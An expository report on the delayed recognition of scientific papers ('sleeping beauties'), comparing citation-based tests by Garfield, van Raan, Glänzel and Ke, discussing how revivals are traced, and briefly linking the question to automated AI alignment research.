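# Delayed recognition of neglected scientific ideas and what enables their revival

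## What it means for an idea to be recognised late

Delayed recognition occurs when a field takes up scientific work that has been available to it for years. Eugene Garfield, the information scientist who created the Science Citation Index, a database of citations between papers, introduced the term in 1980. In *More Delayed Recognition* (1990), he applied it to research that scientists underrate at first and regard highly years later. The usual example is Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity in peas, which biologists took up only in 1900.

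In 2004 Anthony van Raan, who studies science quantitatively, renamed the phenomenon "sleeping beauty". *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) defines a sleeping beauty as a publication that goes unnoticed for a long time and then, almost suddenly, attracts a lot of attention. Other terms also come from the fairy tale. The awakening is when a paper's yearly citations begin to rise sharply, and the prince is the later paper that researchers credit with drawing attention to it. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) added a score, the beauty coefficient, which rises with the length of the neglect and the height of the later citation peak.

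Most of this vocabulary describes citation counts. People usually want to know whether a good idea went unused and what revived it, but citation counts don't show either directly.

### Four fates of a published idea

In the simplest case, nobody who could use the idea reads it. Aghayeva, in *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, mentions papers that appear somewhere obscure and never reach the right readers. The information scientist Don Swanson called such published but little-known findings "undiscovered public knowledge". The language of a paper can have the same effect. In 1946 Otto Bessey, Oliver Lowry and M. J. Brock published a method for measuring the enzyme alkaline phosphatase in blood serum. Two chemists in Japan, Yoshihisa Ohmori and Hiroshi Fujita, had already used the same reagent for the same purpose, but had written in German. Garfield found that by 1988 the 1946 paper had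 more than 2,200 citations, while Ohmori's had 66 and Fujita's fewer than 50. He thought the language might explain the gap. Lowry also pointed to his journal's wider circulation and his group's simpler procedure.

Other papers are read but misunderstood. In *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies that had compared 32,074 quotations and references in medical articles with their sources. About 16.9% were incorrect, and 8.0% were major errors, in which the citing statement did not agree at all with the original claim. The error rate had not improved over the past decade. These errors mostly concern single claims, so the rate does not measure how often a field misreads a whole idea. But *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (2017), a review of research on citing, notes that a work may enter the literature in a form its author would not recognise.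 Better search engines would not help such a paper, because its readers have already found it.

Scientists also reject some ideas that they understand. The first journal to receive Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on the receptors through which adrenaline acts rejected it. The paper also lost a prize competition and, by his account, reached print through his friendship with the physiologist W. F. Hamilton. Ahlquist later wrote that the concept did not fit the ideas physiologists had held about adrenaline since 1890. Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist, called a finding premature when no simple logical steps connect it to the accepted knowledge of its time. Ahlquist's paper averaged eight citations a year until 1958 and peaked at 134 in 1967.

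Scientists may reject an idea for reasons other than prejudice. Experiments in rats from 1923 onwards suggested that the sex glands make a substance, inhibin, that restrains the pituitary. Some attempts to repeat the experiments failed, and interest lapsed. F. H. de Jong, who later reviewed the field, described the years from 1940 to 1965 as a period of denial. Direct evidence accumulated only after that, so a physiologist who doubted inhibin in 1945 could point to the failed replications. Scientists may also neglect an idea without being hostile to it. At meetings in the United States and Europe, Thomas Anderson showed electron microscopists the fine pictures produced by his 1951 method of preparing specimens. He recalled that everyone knew the method but hardly anyone adopted it until scanning electron microscopes became practical.

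Lastly, an idea can look neglected because it has succeeded. Once an idea becomes common property, people use it without citing the paper it came from, which the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation in 1968. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, tried to measure this. They ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together, over the text of physics papers. They then matched set phrases such as "quantum discord" to the papers that had introduced the concepts. They counted a hidden citation whenever an author used the phrase without citing any of those founding papers. They found 343 topics with hidden citations. Founding papers averaged 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit citation, and the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8.

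Meng and colleagues call the figures for single papers provisional, because their method works on topics and they had to divide each topic's total among its papers. The method also needs a phrase that refers to only one discovery, and the founding papers it identified were already famous, with an average of 434 explicit citations against 1.4 for physics papers in general. It would miss an obscure idea that came into common use without acquiring a name.

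### Revival and independent rediscovery

Suppose that in 1961 a chemist called Horn publishes a note in a small trade journal reporting that a certain salt stops a certain kind of glass from clouding. Nobody takes it up. In 1995 a lens maker has the same problem. An engineer there might find Horn's note, try the salt and have clear glass within a month. Or he might never see the note, test several hundred additives before finding that the salt works, and cite Horn only after a referee of his paper points out the earlier result. Either way, Horn's note gets its first citation in 1995, and many more if the lenses sell well.

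This is a revival if the engineer worked from the note, because the written record then contributed to the new work. If he found the salt by trial, it is an independent rediscovery, and the glass would have cleared on the same day without Horn's note, even though she gets the credit. So a long-neglected paper that later gathers many citations may have changed nothing, and anyone who wants to know whether it was worth writing has to ask what would have happened without it. In mixed cases, an old text reaches someone who already has half the answer and saves her the work on the other half.

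Lowry's enzyme method looks like a rediscovery. His group learned before publishing that Ohmori and Fujita had priority, but published anyway. In the recollection Garfield quotes, Lowry acknowledges that they were first and mentions no help from their papers.

Garfield's 1980 essay, which introduced the term "delayed recognition", is itself a case of it, though one that is harder to classify. Mir and Ausloos (2025) traced the essay's citations in *Forsaking your own* and found that other people cited it ten times in 25 years. After van Raan's 2004 paper on sleeping beauties, it drew 187 citations, 141 of them from works that cite both. Mir and Ausloos therefore name van Raan's paper as the prince that woke the essay, though they call it a "feeble awakening". Garfield's essay is not among the three references in van Raan's paper, but another of his publications from the same year does cite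 it. He may have built on Garfield's work, or he may have had the idea himself and found the essay later, and the citation counts are consistent with both possibilities. They do suggest that his paper led later authors back to the essay, which revived its reputation but not necessarily its idea.

### What a citation records

An author can cite an earlier work without having been influenced by it. In *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues asked 9,380 authors to rate how much 17,154 of their own references had shaped the research choices in the citing paper. The respondents rated 54% of these references as a minor or very minor influence, meaning at most something like an added sentence in the discussion. The chance that a reference had a major influence was 6.2% for works with one citation and 15.6% for works with a thousand. A few citations to a neglected paper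 are therefore weak evidence that anybody was using it.

Some citing authors have not looked at the paper at all. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, estimated how many from misprints. They took a celebrated physics paper of 1973 with about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and the most popular one appeared 78 times. Their reasoning was that an author who repeats somebody else's misprint has copied the reference from another paper's list. Give everyone else who made a misprint the benefit of the doubt, and the share of readers among citers is

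R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23,

where D is the number of distinct misprints and T the total. A fuller model, in which people who copy can also add new mistakes, gave 0.22, and a version that followed the build-up of misprints from the first citation gave 0.17. Hence their headline figure of about 20%.

The true rate of unread citation is not small, but it is uncertain because the estimate rests on two assumptions that are open to question. The first is that repeated misprints were copied. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of two authors making the same slip in a four-digit page number at one in 10,000, which is too low a chance because only 36 numbers differ from a given one in a single digit. Coincidence could explain some repeats, though hardly one misprint appearing 78 times. The second assumption is that people who copied a reference had not read the paper. In their later *Theory of citing*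 (2011), they call this natural to assume but concede that it can't be proved rigorously. However, they also counted anyone who had checked the reference against the original or a reliable database as a reader, which lowers their estimate of unread citation. In the survey reported in *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), about 11% of respondents admitted to citing papers they had copied from another list without reading them. That figure is a share of people, not of citations, and it depends on respondents admitting something embarrassing.

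Older work is also harder to assess because the databases have gaps. Garfield had no citation data from before 1945, so he could not say how physiologists first received the inhibin papers of 1923 and 1932. The Web of Science, the successor to his index, now reaches back to 1900, but its early coverage is thin. According to *Caveats for the use of Web of Science Core Collection* (2021), its science index holds 4.16 million articles and reviews from 1900 to 1974, but only 0.11% of them have an abstract, so a topic search can match little more than their titles. Coverage also varies by field. *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) examined documents that Google Scholar lists as highly cited and found that the Web of Science lacked 28.2% of those in the humanities, against 6.0% in business and economics. The most common cause was that the database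 began indexing the journal or conference only after the document was published.

Mir and Ausloos report that the Web of Science, the index Garfield founded, also misattributed citations of his own essays, crediting all citations of the 52 he published in 1980 to a single editorial about his institute's new building. When they looked up his essay on delayed recognition in three databases, they found citation totals of 45, 93 and 205.

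Even when the data are complete and a late rise in citations is real, the rise does not necessarily mean that the paper had hidden merit. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who pick a few random recent papers, cite them and copy some of their references. Some of the simulated papers drew few citations for a decade and then a great many, as a sleeping beauty does. This shows that luck can produce such curves, but not that it produces all of them. The model matched real citation data closely only when papers differed in their chance of being picked.

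### The survivorship problem

Every case history of late recognition starts from an idea that was eventually accepted. Garfield looked for cases among the 750 most-cited papers of 1945 to 1988, each with over 1,300 citations. About 20 had ten or fewer citations a year at age ten and at least ten times as many at age 20. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, searched more broadly among papers from 1980, but still included only those that became highly cited within 20 years. Samples like these have a survivorship problem because they leave out work that remains neglected, both sound work that nobody ever revived and work that scientists were right to ignore.

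*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) includes a table of citation coverage for about 87.6 million papers, of which about 21.4 million (24%) have no recorded citations. The share falls from 39.0% for papers with one author to 14.5% for those with ten or more. Larger teams also cite themselves more, which may explain part of that difference, and some of the uncited papers may be recent or have citations that the database missed. Nobody has sorted the rest into sound and unsound work, and doing so would probably require repeating much of the research.

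Suppose that a field has revived 100 neglected papers. If 200 of its neglected papers were sound, half of the sound ones are eventually revived, and patience is a reasonable policy. If 20,000 were sound, only one in 200 is revived, and the field loses a great deal of good work. The case histories of the 100 revived papers would be identical in both situations. We also cannot use them to estimate what share of ignored papers is worth reading, which is what matters to someone about to open an old, uncited one.

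Explanations of neglect have the same defect. If many revived papers first appeared in obscure journals, this may be because obscurity delays recognition, or only because many papers of every kind appear in obscure journals. We can't tell which without comparing the revived papers with those that were never revived.

Glänzel and Garfield observe that a paper uncited for its first three to five years has little chance of ever being cited. This could be because scientists spot good work early and the papers they neglect deserve it, or because authors find old papers mainly through the reference lists of recent ones. Both explanations predict low citation later on, so the pattern can't show which is right. In the simulation by Simkin and Roychowdhury, a paper that goes one year without a citation never gets another, whatever its quality.

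### Why AI safety researchers now ask

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend, including systems that may become more capable than those people. Researchers disagree about how to do this, and most of the effort goes into a few approaches. A heterodox alignment agenda is a written programme for making AI systems safe that most of the field does not pursue. An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research tasks with limited human help. If automated researchers come to do a good part of alignment research, they might take up an agenda that no human will work on today, provided that somebody has written it down. Writing it down for them is a bet on revival, which fails if they would have reached the same ideas unaided or if they cannot tell a sound agenda from the proposals that people were right to ignore.

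## How common late recognition is in citation records

Estimates of the share of papers recognized late range from about one in 28,000 to one in a hundred, mostly because researchers chose different tests. Nobody has found a natural boundary between papers recognized late and those that merely started slowly, so each study sets its own cutoff, and small changes to the cutoff greatly change the count.

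### Counting with cut-offs

Garfield's 1990 essay counts a paper as recognized late if it had ten or fewer citations at age ten and at least ten times as many at age 20. At the start of the essay, the first condition could mean ten citations in total, but Garfield later restates it as ten or fewer per year, and only that reading fits his examples. Ahlquist's paper on adrenaline receptors, for example, received eight citations a year and had about 80 by 1958.

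Ahlquist's paper, at eight citations a year, was hardly neglected. At that rate it would have passed 15 citations in two years, whereas three quarters of the papers published in 1980 had 15 or fewer after 21 years. Garfield also applied his test by hand and somewhat loosely. He included the 1946 paper on measuring alkaline phosphatase even though it had 11 citations at age ten, one more than the test allowed.

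About 20 of the 750 papers he searched passed, or roughly one in 37. This ratio measures how often a celebrated paper had a slow start. Later researchers mostly asked how often a paper of any kind becomes celebrated late, which must be much rarer.

In *Better Late Than Never?* (2003), Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs tracked citations up to 2000 for the roughly 450,000 papers in the 1980 volume of the Science Citation Index. They tested two definitions of neglect, at most one citation in the first three years and at most two in the first five. At first they called a paper highly cited if it then gathered 100 citations, and found 77 papers recognized late under the three-year test and 29 under the five-year test. But in several journals the average paper drew about 100 citations over the period, so they changed the requirement to at least 50 citations and ten times the journal's average. The counts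 fell to 60 and 16.

Some papers count as late under the three-year test but not under the five-year one. One is a 1980 paper that introduced a formula for soil water retention that became standard in hydrology. It had no citations by the end of 1982, eight by the end of 1984 and 1,151 by 2000. A German medical article is also among the 60, although it had 19 citations by its fifth year.

Another of the 60 papers was never neglected. It dealt with how to judge the fit of statistical models in psychology, and social scientists had cited it often since 1981, more than 2,000 times by 2000. But Glänzel and colleagues counted only citations in the Science Citation Index, where the paper's citations rose late.

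Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, replaced the single test with three quantities that he could vary:

- the length of the sleep, from five to ten years after publication;
- its depth, where an average of at most one citation a year is a deep sleep and one to two a year a less deep one;
- the awakening intensity, meaning the citations a paper receives in the four years after the sleep, with 21 to 30 as the lowest class.

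He excluded self-citations. His database held about a million papers from 1988. Of these, 48 slept deeply for ten years and then drew at least 21 citations in the next four. Another 311 did so after a less deep sleep. He estimated that looser criteria would yield between 100 and 1,000 cases a year.

Only one paper in the search met the strictest settings, with no citations for ten years and more than 60 in the following four. The physicist Larry Romans published it in 1986 on supergravity, a theory of gravity and particles. Joseph Polchinski cited it in 1995, and 64 citations followed. According to van Raan, Polchinski had found the same phenomenon independently, and a colleague then remembered Romans's paper. The most extreme sleeping beauty in the data therefore looks more like an independent rediscovery than a revival.

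### The beauty coefficient

Qing Ke and colleagues wanted a measure without cut-offs. The beauty coefficient, which they proposed in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, compares a paper's citation history with a straight line. Let c(t) be the number of citations the paper receives at age t, and let T be the age at which it has its best year. The line runs from the paper's citations in its year of publication to its peak:

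L(t) = c(0) + [c(T) − c(0)] · t / T

The coefficient adds up how far the paper falls short of this line in each year, and divides each shortfall by that year's citations, or by 1 if there are none:

B = Σ [L(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t)), summed from t = 0 to t = T

If a paper has no citations at ages 0 to 9 and 20 at age 10, the line rises by two citations a year, so the yearly shortfalls are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. The divisor is always 1, and B = 90. If the same paper also has two citations a year at ages 1 to 9, each of those shortfalls drops by two and the divisor becomes 2. The yearly terms are then 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, so these 18 early citations reduce B by more than half, to 36.

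A paper whose citations rise in a straight line scores zero, as does one whose citations peak in its first year. A paper that rises fast and then levels off before its peak scores below zero. For a paper with no citations before its peak year, the sum reduces to c(T) · (T − 1) / 2. The weakness of this measure is that a high score can come from either a big burst of citations or a very long wait for very few. For example, a paper that receives its first two citations at age 91 scores 90.

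The awakening year is the year in which the citation curve lies farthest from the line. Ke and colleagues measure the distance at right angles to the line:

d(t) = |[c(T) − c(0)] · t − T · c(t) + T · c(0)| / √([c(T) − c(0)]² + T²)

The denominator is the same in every year of a paper's life, so the rule picks the year with the largest gap between L(t) and c(t). Both versions of the example paper awaken at age 9, the last quiet year before the burst. The rule assigns an awakening year to every paper, even one that never had a burst, so the year is meaningful only when the score is high. The year also depends on the database. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper, which questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete, awakens in 1987 if only citations from the American Physical Society's journals are counted, and in 1994 in the Web of Science.

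### How the scores are spread

Ke and colleagues computed B for 384,649 papers in the American Physical Society's journals and 22,379,244 papers in the Web of Science. They included only papers with at least one citation, which excluded 12.8 million Web of Science papers, more than a third of the total.

Most scores were low, but 65.6% of the Web of Science papers scored above zero, so a mild delay is usual. Higher scores are steadily rarer, with no gap or second peak that would separate sleeping beauties from other papers. In the physics data, a power law fits the scores above about 22, so the number of papers drops by the same factor each time the score doubles. In the Web of Science, the top 1% of papers begins at a score of 33.2, the top 0.1% at about 90.5, and the top thousand papers at 318. The example paper with B = 90 would just miss the top 0.1%, and the version with B = 36 would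 be in the top 1%.

Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, the way dissolved substances stick to surfaces, has the highest score, 11,600, and an awakening year of 2002. William Hummers and Richard Offeman's 1958 recipe for graphitic oxide is second, with a score of 10,769 and an awakening year of 2007. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis also has an awakening year of 2002. The paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen ranks fourteenth, so an author's fame does not prevent a late peak.

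Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, pointed out that much theoretical work treats citation as a random process, in which an awakening need not reflect the paper's worth. To see whether chance could produce a curve like Freundlich's, Ke and colleagues tested two such processes on the physics papers. In one, they repeatedly swapped citations between papers at random, keeping each paper's total citations and references and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest score after the swapping was 30, against 1,722 in the real data. As the literature grows, a random citation becomes less likely to land on any particular old paper, so citations to a paper in the reshuffled data fall off early.

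For the other test, they rebuilt the physics literature from the 1890s onwards, adding the true number of papers each year. Each new reference went to an earlier paper with a probability proportional to one plus the citations it already had, so papers with many citations attracted more, a process called preferential attachment. This test too produced a much narrower range of scores, with a clear upper limit.

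These results rule out two chance explanations but not others. Simkin and Roychowdhury's simulation, in which authors copy references from recent papers, does produce late bursts of citations. Both of Ke and colleagues' baselines also ignore subject, while real papers awaken in groups that share a subject. Five of the nine highest-scoring physics papers concern double exchange, a mechanism behind the magnetism of certain manganese compounds, and all five awaken in 1994, so a count of papers treats one event as five cases.

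The growth of science also inflates the scores. Van Raan's counts for physics rose from about 75,000 papers in 1980 to 250,000 in 2013, doubling roughly every 19 years. Suppose a paper has five citations in its first year, and its yearly citations double every 20 years until they reach 80 at age 80. It has roughly kept its share of the field's attention, so it was never neglected. Yet its B is about 66, well inside the top 1%.

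This may explain some odd entries in the lists. Abraham Maslow's 1943 paper on human motivation has an awakening year of 1998, decades after his theory had become standard in psychology textbooks. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing scores across disciplines or ages may be problematic.

### Whether delayed recognition is a myth

Glänzel and Garfield called delayed recognition a myth in 2004, while Ke and colleagues concluded in 2015 that it is not exceptional. To compare these seemingly opposite findings, the table puts the main counts on a common scale, using the cutoffs Ke and colleagues used to group their papers. They did not propose any of these cutoffs as the definition of a sleeping beauty, and their shares exclude uncited papers.

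| Study | Test | Papers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues | At most 2 citations in five years, then at least 50 and ten times the journal's average | 0.4 |
| Ke and colleagues | B of at least 318 | 0.4 |
| van Raan | At most 1 citation a year for ten years, then at least 21 in four years | 0.5 |
| Glänzel and colleagues | At most 1 citation in three years, then at least 50 and ten times the journal's average | 1.3 |
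| van Raan | At most 2 citations a year for ten years, then at least 21 in four years | 3.6 |
| Ke and colleagues | B of at least 90.5 | 10 |
| Ke and colleagues | B of at least 33.2 | 100 |

How common sleeping beauties are depends on the threshold chosen for B. A threshold of 318 gives the same rate as the strictest test of 2003, while lowering it to 33 makes them common. Aghayeva writes that the 2015 study raised van Raan's estimate, which she gives as 0.01% of papers, at least a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase would mean 1% of papers, but the top 1% of any list contains 1% of its entries whatever the list measures, so the study did not find that many more neglected papers.

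There is little dispute about the shape of the data. Glänzel and Garfield acknowledge in their article's subtitle that premature discovery, "while rare, does occur". Van Raan had described a continuous range from mild to extreme cases eleven years before Ke and colleagues measured one.

The 2004 article misstates its main figure. It reports that 60 papers, or 1.3 per 10,000, attracted few citations for five years. In the 2003 study, 60 papers met the three-year test and 16 met the five-year test. The correct number would have strengthened the article's case that delayed recognition is rare.

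It errs in the other direction when it says that a paper uncited for its first three to five years has a low chance of ever being cited. By the end of 1982, 60% of the 1980 papers had been cited, and by the end of 2000 only 21.5% were still uncited. So 18.5% were first cited in between, or 46% of those uncited after three years. For papers uncited after five years, the chance was about 30%. Glänzel and colleagues give much lower figures, under a quarter and under 12%, but those appear to be shares of all papers that were ever cited.

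Most of these late starters were never cited much, which is the sceptics' better argument. Of the papers with no citations through 1984, only 0.3% had more than 15 by 2000, compared with 25% of all papers. Papers first cited in the sixth year after publication ended up with about a tenth as many citations, on average, as those cited immediately. Adjusting for the shorter time they had left to collect citations raises this only to 14%. But 0.3% is still about 400 papers from a single year, compared with the 16 that passed the strict test.

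The two sides differ on one factual question, how long a researcher has to wait before counting. Glänzel and colleagues stopped at 21 years, van Raan's 2004 search covered at most 14, and Garfield's test uses age 20. Every one of Ke and colleagues' top 15 papers slept for at least 46 years. None of the earlier searches could have found such a paper, however loose their other criteria. No search run in 2004 with 1980 as its starting year could have found one either.

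Glänzel and Garfield used the word "myth" to answer scientists who dismissed citation counts as a way to evaluate research because their best work might be ahead of its time. A few exceptions in 10,000 papers hardly matter when judging a university department over five years, so Glänzel and Garfield are right about that use. Ke and colleagues are also right that a short citation window misses some of the papers that later generations cite most. Their point matters more when deciding whether to search old literature, because a few good finds are enough to make a search worthwhile.

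### How the odds change with time

From his 2004 counts, van Raan derived a formula for the number of sleeping beauties, N:

N ∝ s^−2.7 · cs^2.5 · cw^−6.6

Here s is the length of the sleep, cs is its depth, measured as the rate of citation during it, and cw is the intensity of the awakening. At a given depth, sleeps twice as long are about 6.5 times rarer. Awakenings twice as intense are about 97 times rarer, which he called the steepest dependence anyone had found in citation analysis.

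The probability that a sleeping paper awakens depends on the number of sleeping papers as well as the number that awaken. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, which presents van Raan's later data on physics, includes both. Of 989,205 papers with no citations in their first five years, 52 went on to average at least five a year over the next two, or about one in 19,000. Of 555,276 papers with none in their first ten years, three did so, or about one in 185,000. The second rate is about a tenth of the first, but it rests on only three papers.

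For papers that averaged up to one citation a year during their sleep, the odds of awakening fell from one in 600 after five years to one in 2,100 after ten. This smaller drop agrees with van Raan's earlier finding that the length of sleep matters less when the sleep is less deep. *The occurrence of sleeping beauty publications in medical research* (2019), which looked at medical papers cited in patents, also found that the probability of awakening falls rapidly as a deep sleep lengthens.

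The number of cases falls very steeply as the required awakening intensity rises, and this seems partly due to the period over which van Raan counted citations. Many papers' citation rates are still rising when a short period ends. Among physics papers that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years, raising the requirement from five citations a year to ten cuts the number of cases from 871 to 20 if citations are counted over the two years right after the sleep. If they are counted over ten years, the number falls only from 389 to 41.

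The rate at which ignored papers awaken can fall over time even if no single paper's chance changes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ignored papers are sound and each has a 10% chance of awakening in any year, while the other 900 have none. In the first year ten papers awaken, or 1% of the total. Ten years later about 35 sound papers remain among 935, and three or four awaken in the year, which is under 0.4%. The group's rate has fallen by more than half, although each remaining sound paper still has a 10% chance. Real papers may well lose their chances as methods and vocabulary change, but a falling rate for the whole group is not enough to establish that they do.

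### Garfield's 1980 essay under each test

In a December 2025 preprint, Mir and Ausloos applied several of these tests to Garfield's own essay on the subject. By 1990 the essay had 21 citations, 16 of them from Garfield himself. Over the next ten years it gained four more. Mir and Ausloos read Garfield's first condition as a limit of ten citations in total, which the essay exceeded. It also failed his second condition, which would have required 210 citations in the next decade.

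If the first condition is applied to citations per year, as Garfield's own examples require, the essay meets it and fails only the tenfold rise. Other authors cited the essay at most once a year through 2002, and Garfield did not cite it at all between 1994 and 2003, so it received at most one citation in the year it turned 20.

Mir and Ausloos call the essay a clear sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria, which exclude self-citations, but it falls one citation short. Its sleep was long and deep enough. However, the lowest class of awakening in van Raan's 2004 study starts at 21 citations in four years, and Mir and Ausloos count 20 from 2007, when they date the awakening, to 2010.

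The essay does better on the beauty coefficient (B). Its yearly citations peaked at 19 in both 2018 and 2023, so B is 159.55 or 144.62, depending on the peak used. Either score would be in the top 0.1% of Ke and colleagues' Web of Science papers. The comparison is rough because Mir and Ausloos combined three databases and had 14 more years of citations.

They also suggest that Garfield would have reached the opposite conclusion in 2004 if he had included his own essay, which was published in the year that he and Glänzel sampled. That seems wrong, because other authors had cited the essay only ten times by 2004, and the test required 50 citations. Even if the essay had passed, the count would have risen only from 60 papers to 61.

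### The odds for a paper that is still ignored

None of these tests can help a reader judge a paper that is still uncited, because they work only after a paper's awakening. The example paper that scores 90 at age ten scored zero at age nine, as did every worthless uncited paper of the same age.

Van Raan's physics data come closest to showing how likely a neglected paper is to be valuable. Among papers that averaged no more than one citation a year in their first decade, about one in 2,100 awakened, meaning that it attracted citations soon afterwards. The share that are valuable could be very different. Some of the other 2,099 papers may be sound work that nobody has gone back to, which is the survivorship problem again. The one that awakens may owe its citations to a fashion in its subject, as a minor paper on double exchange might have in 1994.

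## What citation records show about how papers are revived

A citation history shows when citations to a neglected paper rose, but not why. To find the reason, researchers usually look for the paper's "prince", the later paper that drew attention to it. They have no agreed method for identifying the prince, although many claims about how old papers are revived depend on which paper they choose.

### Choosing a prince

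The original rule picks the first paper to cite the sleeping beauty. This makes sense if nobody cites the old paper until the surge begins, but most neglected papers are cited occasionally, and the first citation may come decades before anyone else takes an interest.

The main alternative uses co-citation, which occurs when a third paper cites two earlier ones together. Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021), in *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, applied it to 61.5 million papers in the Scopus database. They took the top 5% of papers by citations, adjusted for field and year, and counted the 1% of these with the highest beauty coefficients as sleeping beauties, which gave them 36,847. For each one, they chose as prince the citing paper that the other citing papers cited most often. The prince also had to be published within five years before or after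 the awakening.

To check their method, they collected 16 pairs of sleeping beauties and princes that earlier studies had named. Their search found ten of the 16 sleeping beauties. For those ten, the co-citation rule picked the expected prince four times and the first-citation rule picked it twice. These counts are generous, because they include any pick that shared an author with the expected prince.

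With only ten cases, four against two is a negligible difference. The earlier studies had also chosen their princes by mixtures of the same rules, so the test measures how well the rules agree, not how often any of them finds the paper that revived the old work. Miura and colleagues suggest that agreement is low because one paper may discover the old work, another re-evaluate it and a third build a field on it.

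One of their own pairs fits that explanation. The sleeping beauty is a 1974 paper on how the jellyfish *Aequorea* produces light, and the prince is a 1996 paper on improved versions of the jellyfish's green fluorescent protein. But in papers from 1994 and 1995, biologists had already worked out how to use the protein as a marker in genetic engineering, so the rule picked a paper that came after the breakthrough.

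Looking by hand for the "prince", the paper that triggered a revival, is more informative but relies on hindsight. In *Sleeping beauties cited in patents*, van Raan (2017) examined a 1992 paper by Tassiulas and Ephremides on scheduling traffic in radio networks. Only nine papers by other researchers cited it in its first decade, five of them with the same first author. Citations took off in 2003. A widely cited 1999 paper by McKeown and colleagues had mentioned it, but no surge followed, so van Raan called that paper an "early passing prince". He preferred a 2003 paper by Neely and colleagues, which shared references with both the 1992 paper and the other early papers citing it. If the surge had begun in 2000, he would probably have chosen McKeown's paper. Tassiulas had also kept citing his own work, so he may have helped to revive it.

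In the Scopus data, princes appeared on average 27.9 years after their sleeping beauties, but this average depends heavily on the length of the records. They ran from 1970 to 2020, so no gap could exceed 50 years. When Miura and colleagues shortened the window from 50 years to 30 in steps of five, the average fell to 25.9, 22.7, 19.3 and 16.0 years, staying at a little over half the length of the window. Their selection method contributes to this pattern, because the beauty coefficient rises with the length of the wait and they kept only the papers with the highest scores. The same method applied to records from 1900 onwards would almost certainly give a longer average.

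### Whether the prince comes from another field

*Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* suggests that the most extreme sleeping beauties awaken when researchers in another discipline discover them. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from journals in other subject categories. Lower-scoring papers received a much smaller share of their citations from other categories.

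Miura and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Only 29.4% of their princes came from a different field than the sleeping beauty, whereas 38.2% of citations crossed fields in a random sample from the same years as the princes' citations. They conclude that a researcher may find a paper in their own field that is worth awakening.

Both findings can be true because Ke and colleagues counted all the citations a paper received, most of which came after its awakening, while Miura and colleagues counted only the citation from its "prince", the paper that revived it. If a chemist revives an old chemistry paper, and 50 other chemists and 400 engineers then cite it, Ke's method counts most of its citations as coming from outside chemistry, while Miura's counts the revival as coming from within it.

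The samples differ too. Ke's thousand papers come from more than a century of science and all score at least 318, while Miura's were published from 1970 onwards and score as low as 73. Perhaps only the most extreme cases need a new discipline to take them up, or perhaps very old papers have had more time to spread.

The two groups also drew the boundaries between fields differently. Ke and colleagues used journal categories, some of which are closely related, so a paper in a general chemistry journal counts as cited from outside its field when a physical chemistry journal cites it. *Nature* and *Science* belong to a category called "multidisciplinary sciences", so citations to a biology paper in *Nature* count as external even when they come from biology journals. That category was the third most common source of sleeping beauties.

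Miura and colleagues instead used an algorithm that sorts papers into fields by who cites whom, so a citation between two papers makes them more likely to be placed in the same field. This probably matters most for a sleeping beauty, because it has few other citations and the prince's citation may largely determine its field. The method could therefore explain part of the gap between 29.4% and 38.2%.

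When a prince came from another field, the algorithm often later placed it in the same field as the paper it revived. By 2020 this had happened to 52% of these cross-field pairs, compared with 24% of the random citations that had crossed fields. Some revivals may well have created new fields. However, the co-citation rule selects pairs that many later papers cite together, and those same citations lead the algorithm to group the pair.

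In one of the most distant pairs, a method does seem to have moved between disciplines. A 1972 paper proposed double sampling, in which inspectors recheck part of a sample more accurately, to correct for misclassified items in quality control. Its prince, a 2004 paper, used double sampling to allow for errors in genetic studies. The geneticists probably took the method from the statistical literature, although the citation alone can't prove this.

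### What changed before papers awakened

In physics, neglected theories were often revived by later experiments. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) points out that well-known sleeping beauties analysed systems that experimenters could not yet test but might one day. In 1947 Philip Wallace calculated how electrons behave in a single layer of graphite, now called graphene. Physics Today dates the paper's awakening to 2003, when Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov found a way to make such layers. The papers on double exchange awakened in 1994, when a team at Siemens reported that a magnetic field strongly changes the electrical resistance of the kind of crystal those papers had described. Rolf Landauer's 1957 theory of conduction received little attention until the 1980s, when experimenters began to make circuits in which electrons travel without scattering.

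Graphene research probably also revived Hummers and Offeman's 1958 recipe for graphitic oxide, whose citations rose sharply from 2007. Chemists can separate the oxide into single sheets and then remove most of the oxygen, which is a practical way to make a form of graphene. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* describes a third case, Takeda and Shiraishi's 1994 calculations on flat honeycomb sheets of silicon. The paper was rarely cited for almost 15 years, until graphene researchers took an interest.

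These papers benefited from the same discovery, but they did not contribute equally to later work. A laboratory that makes graphitic oxide by the 1958 recipe, or a modified version of it, is using the old paper. A physicist who needed Wallace's result in 2004 could have derived it again from textbook methods, so the citation might only give Wallace credit. The recipe is therefore more clearly a revival than the calculation, although both have the same kind of citation curve.

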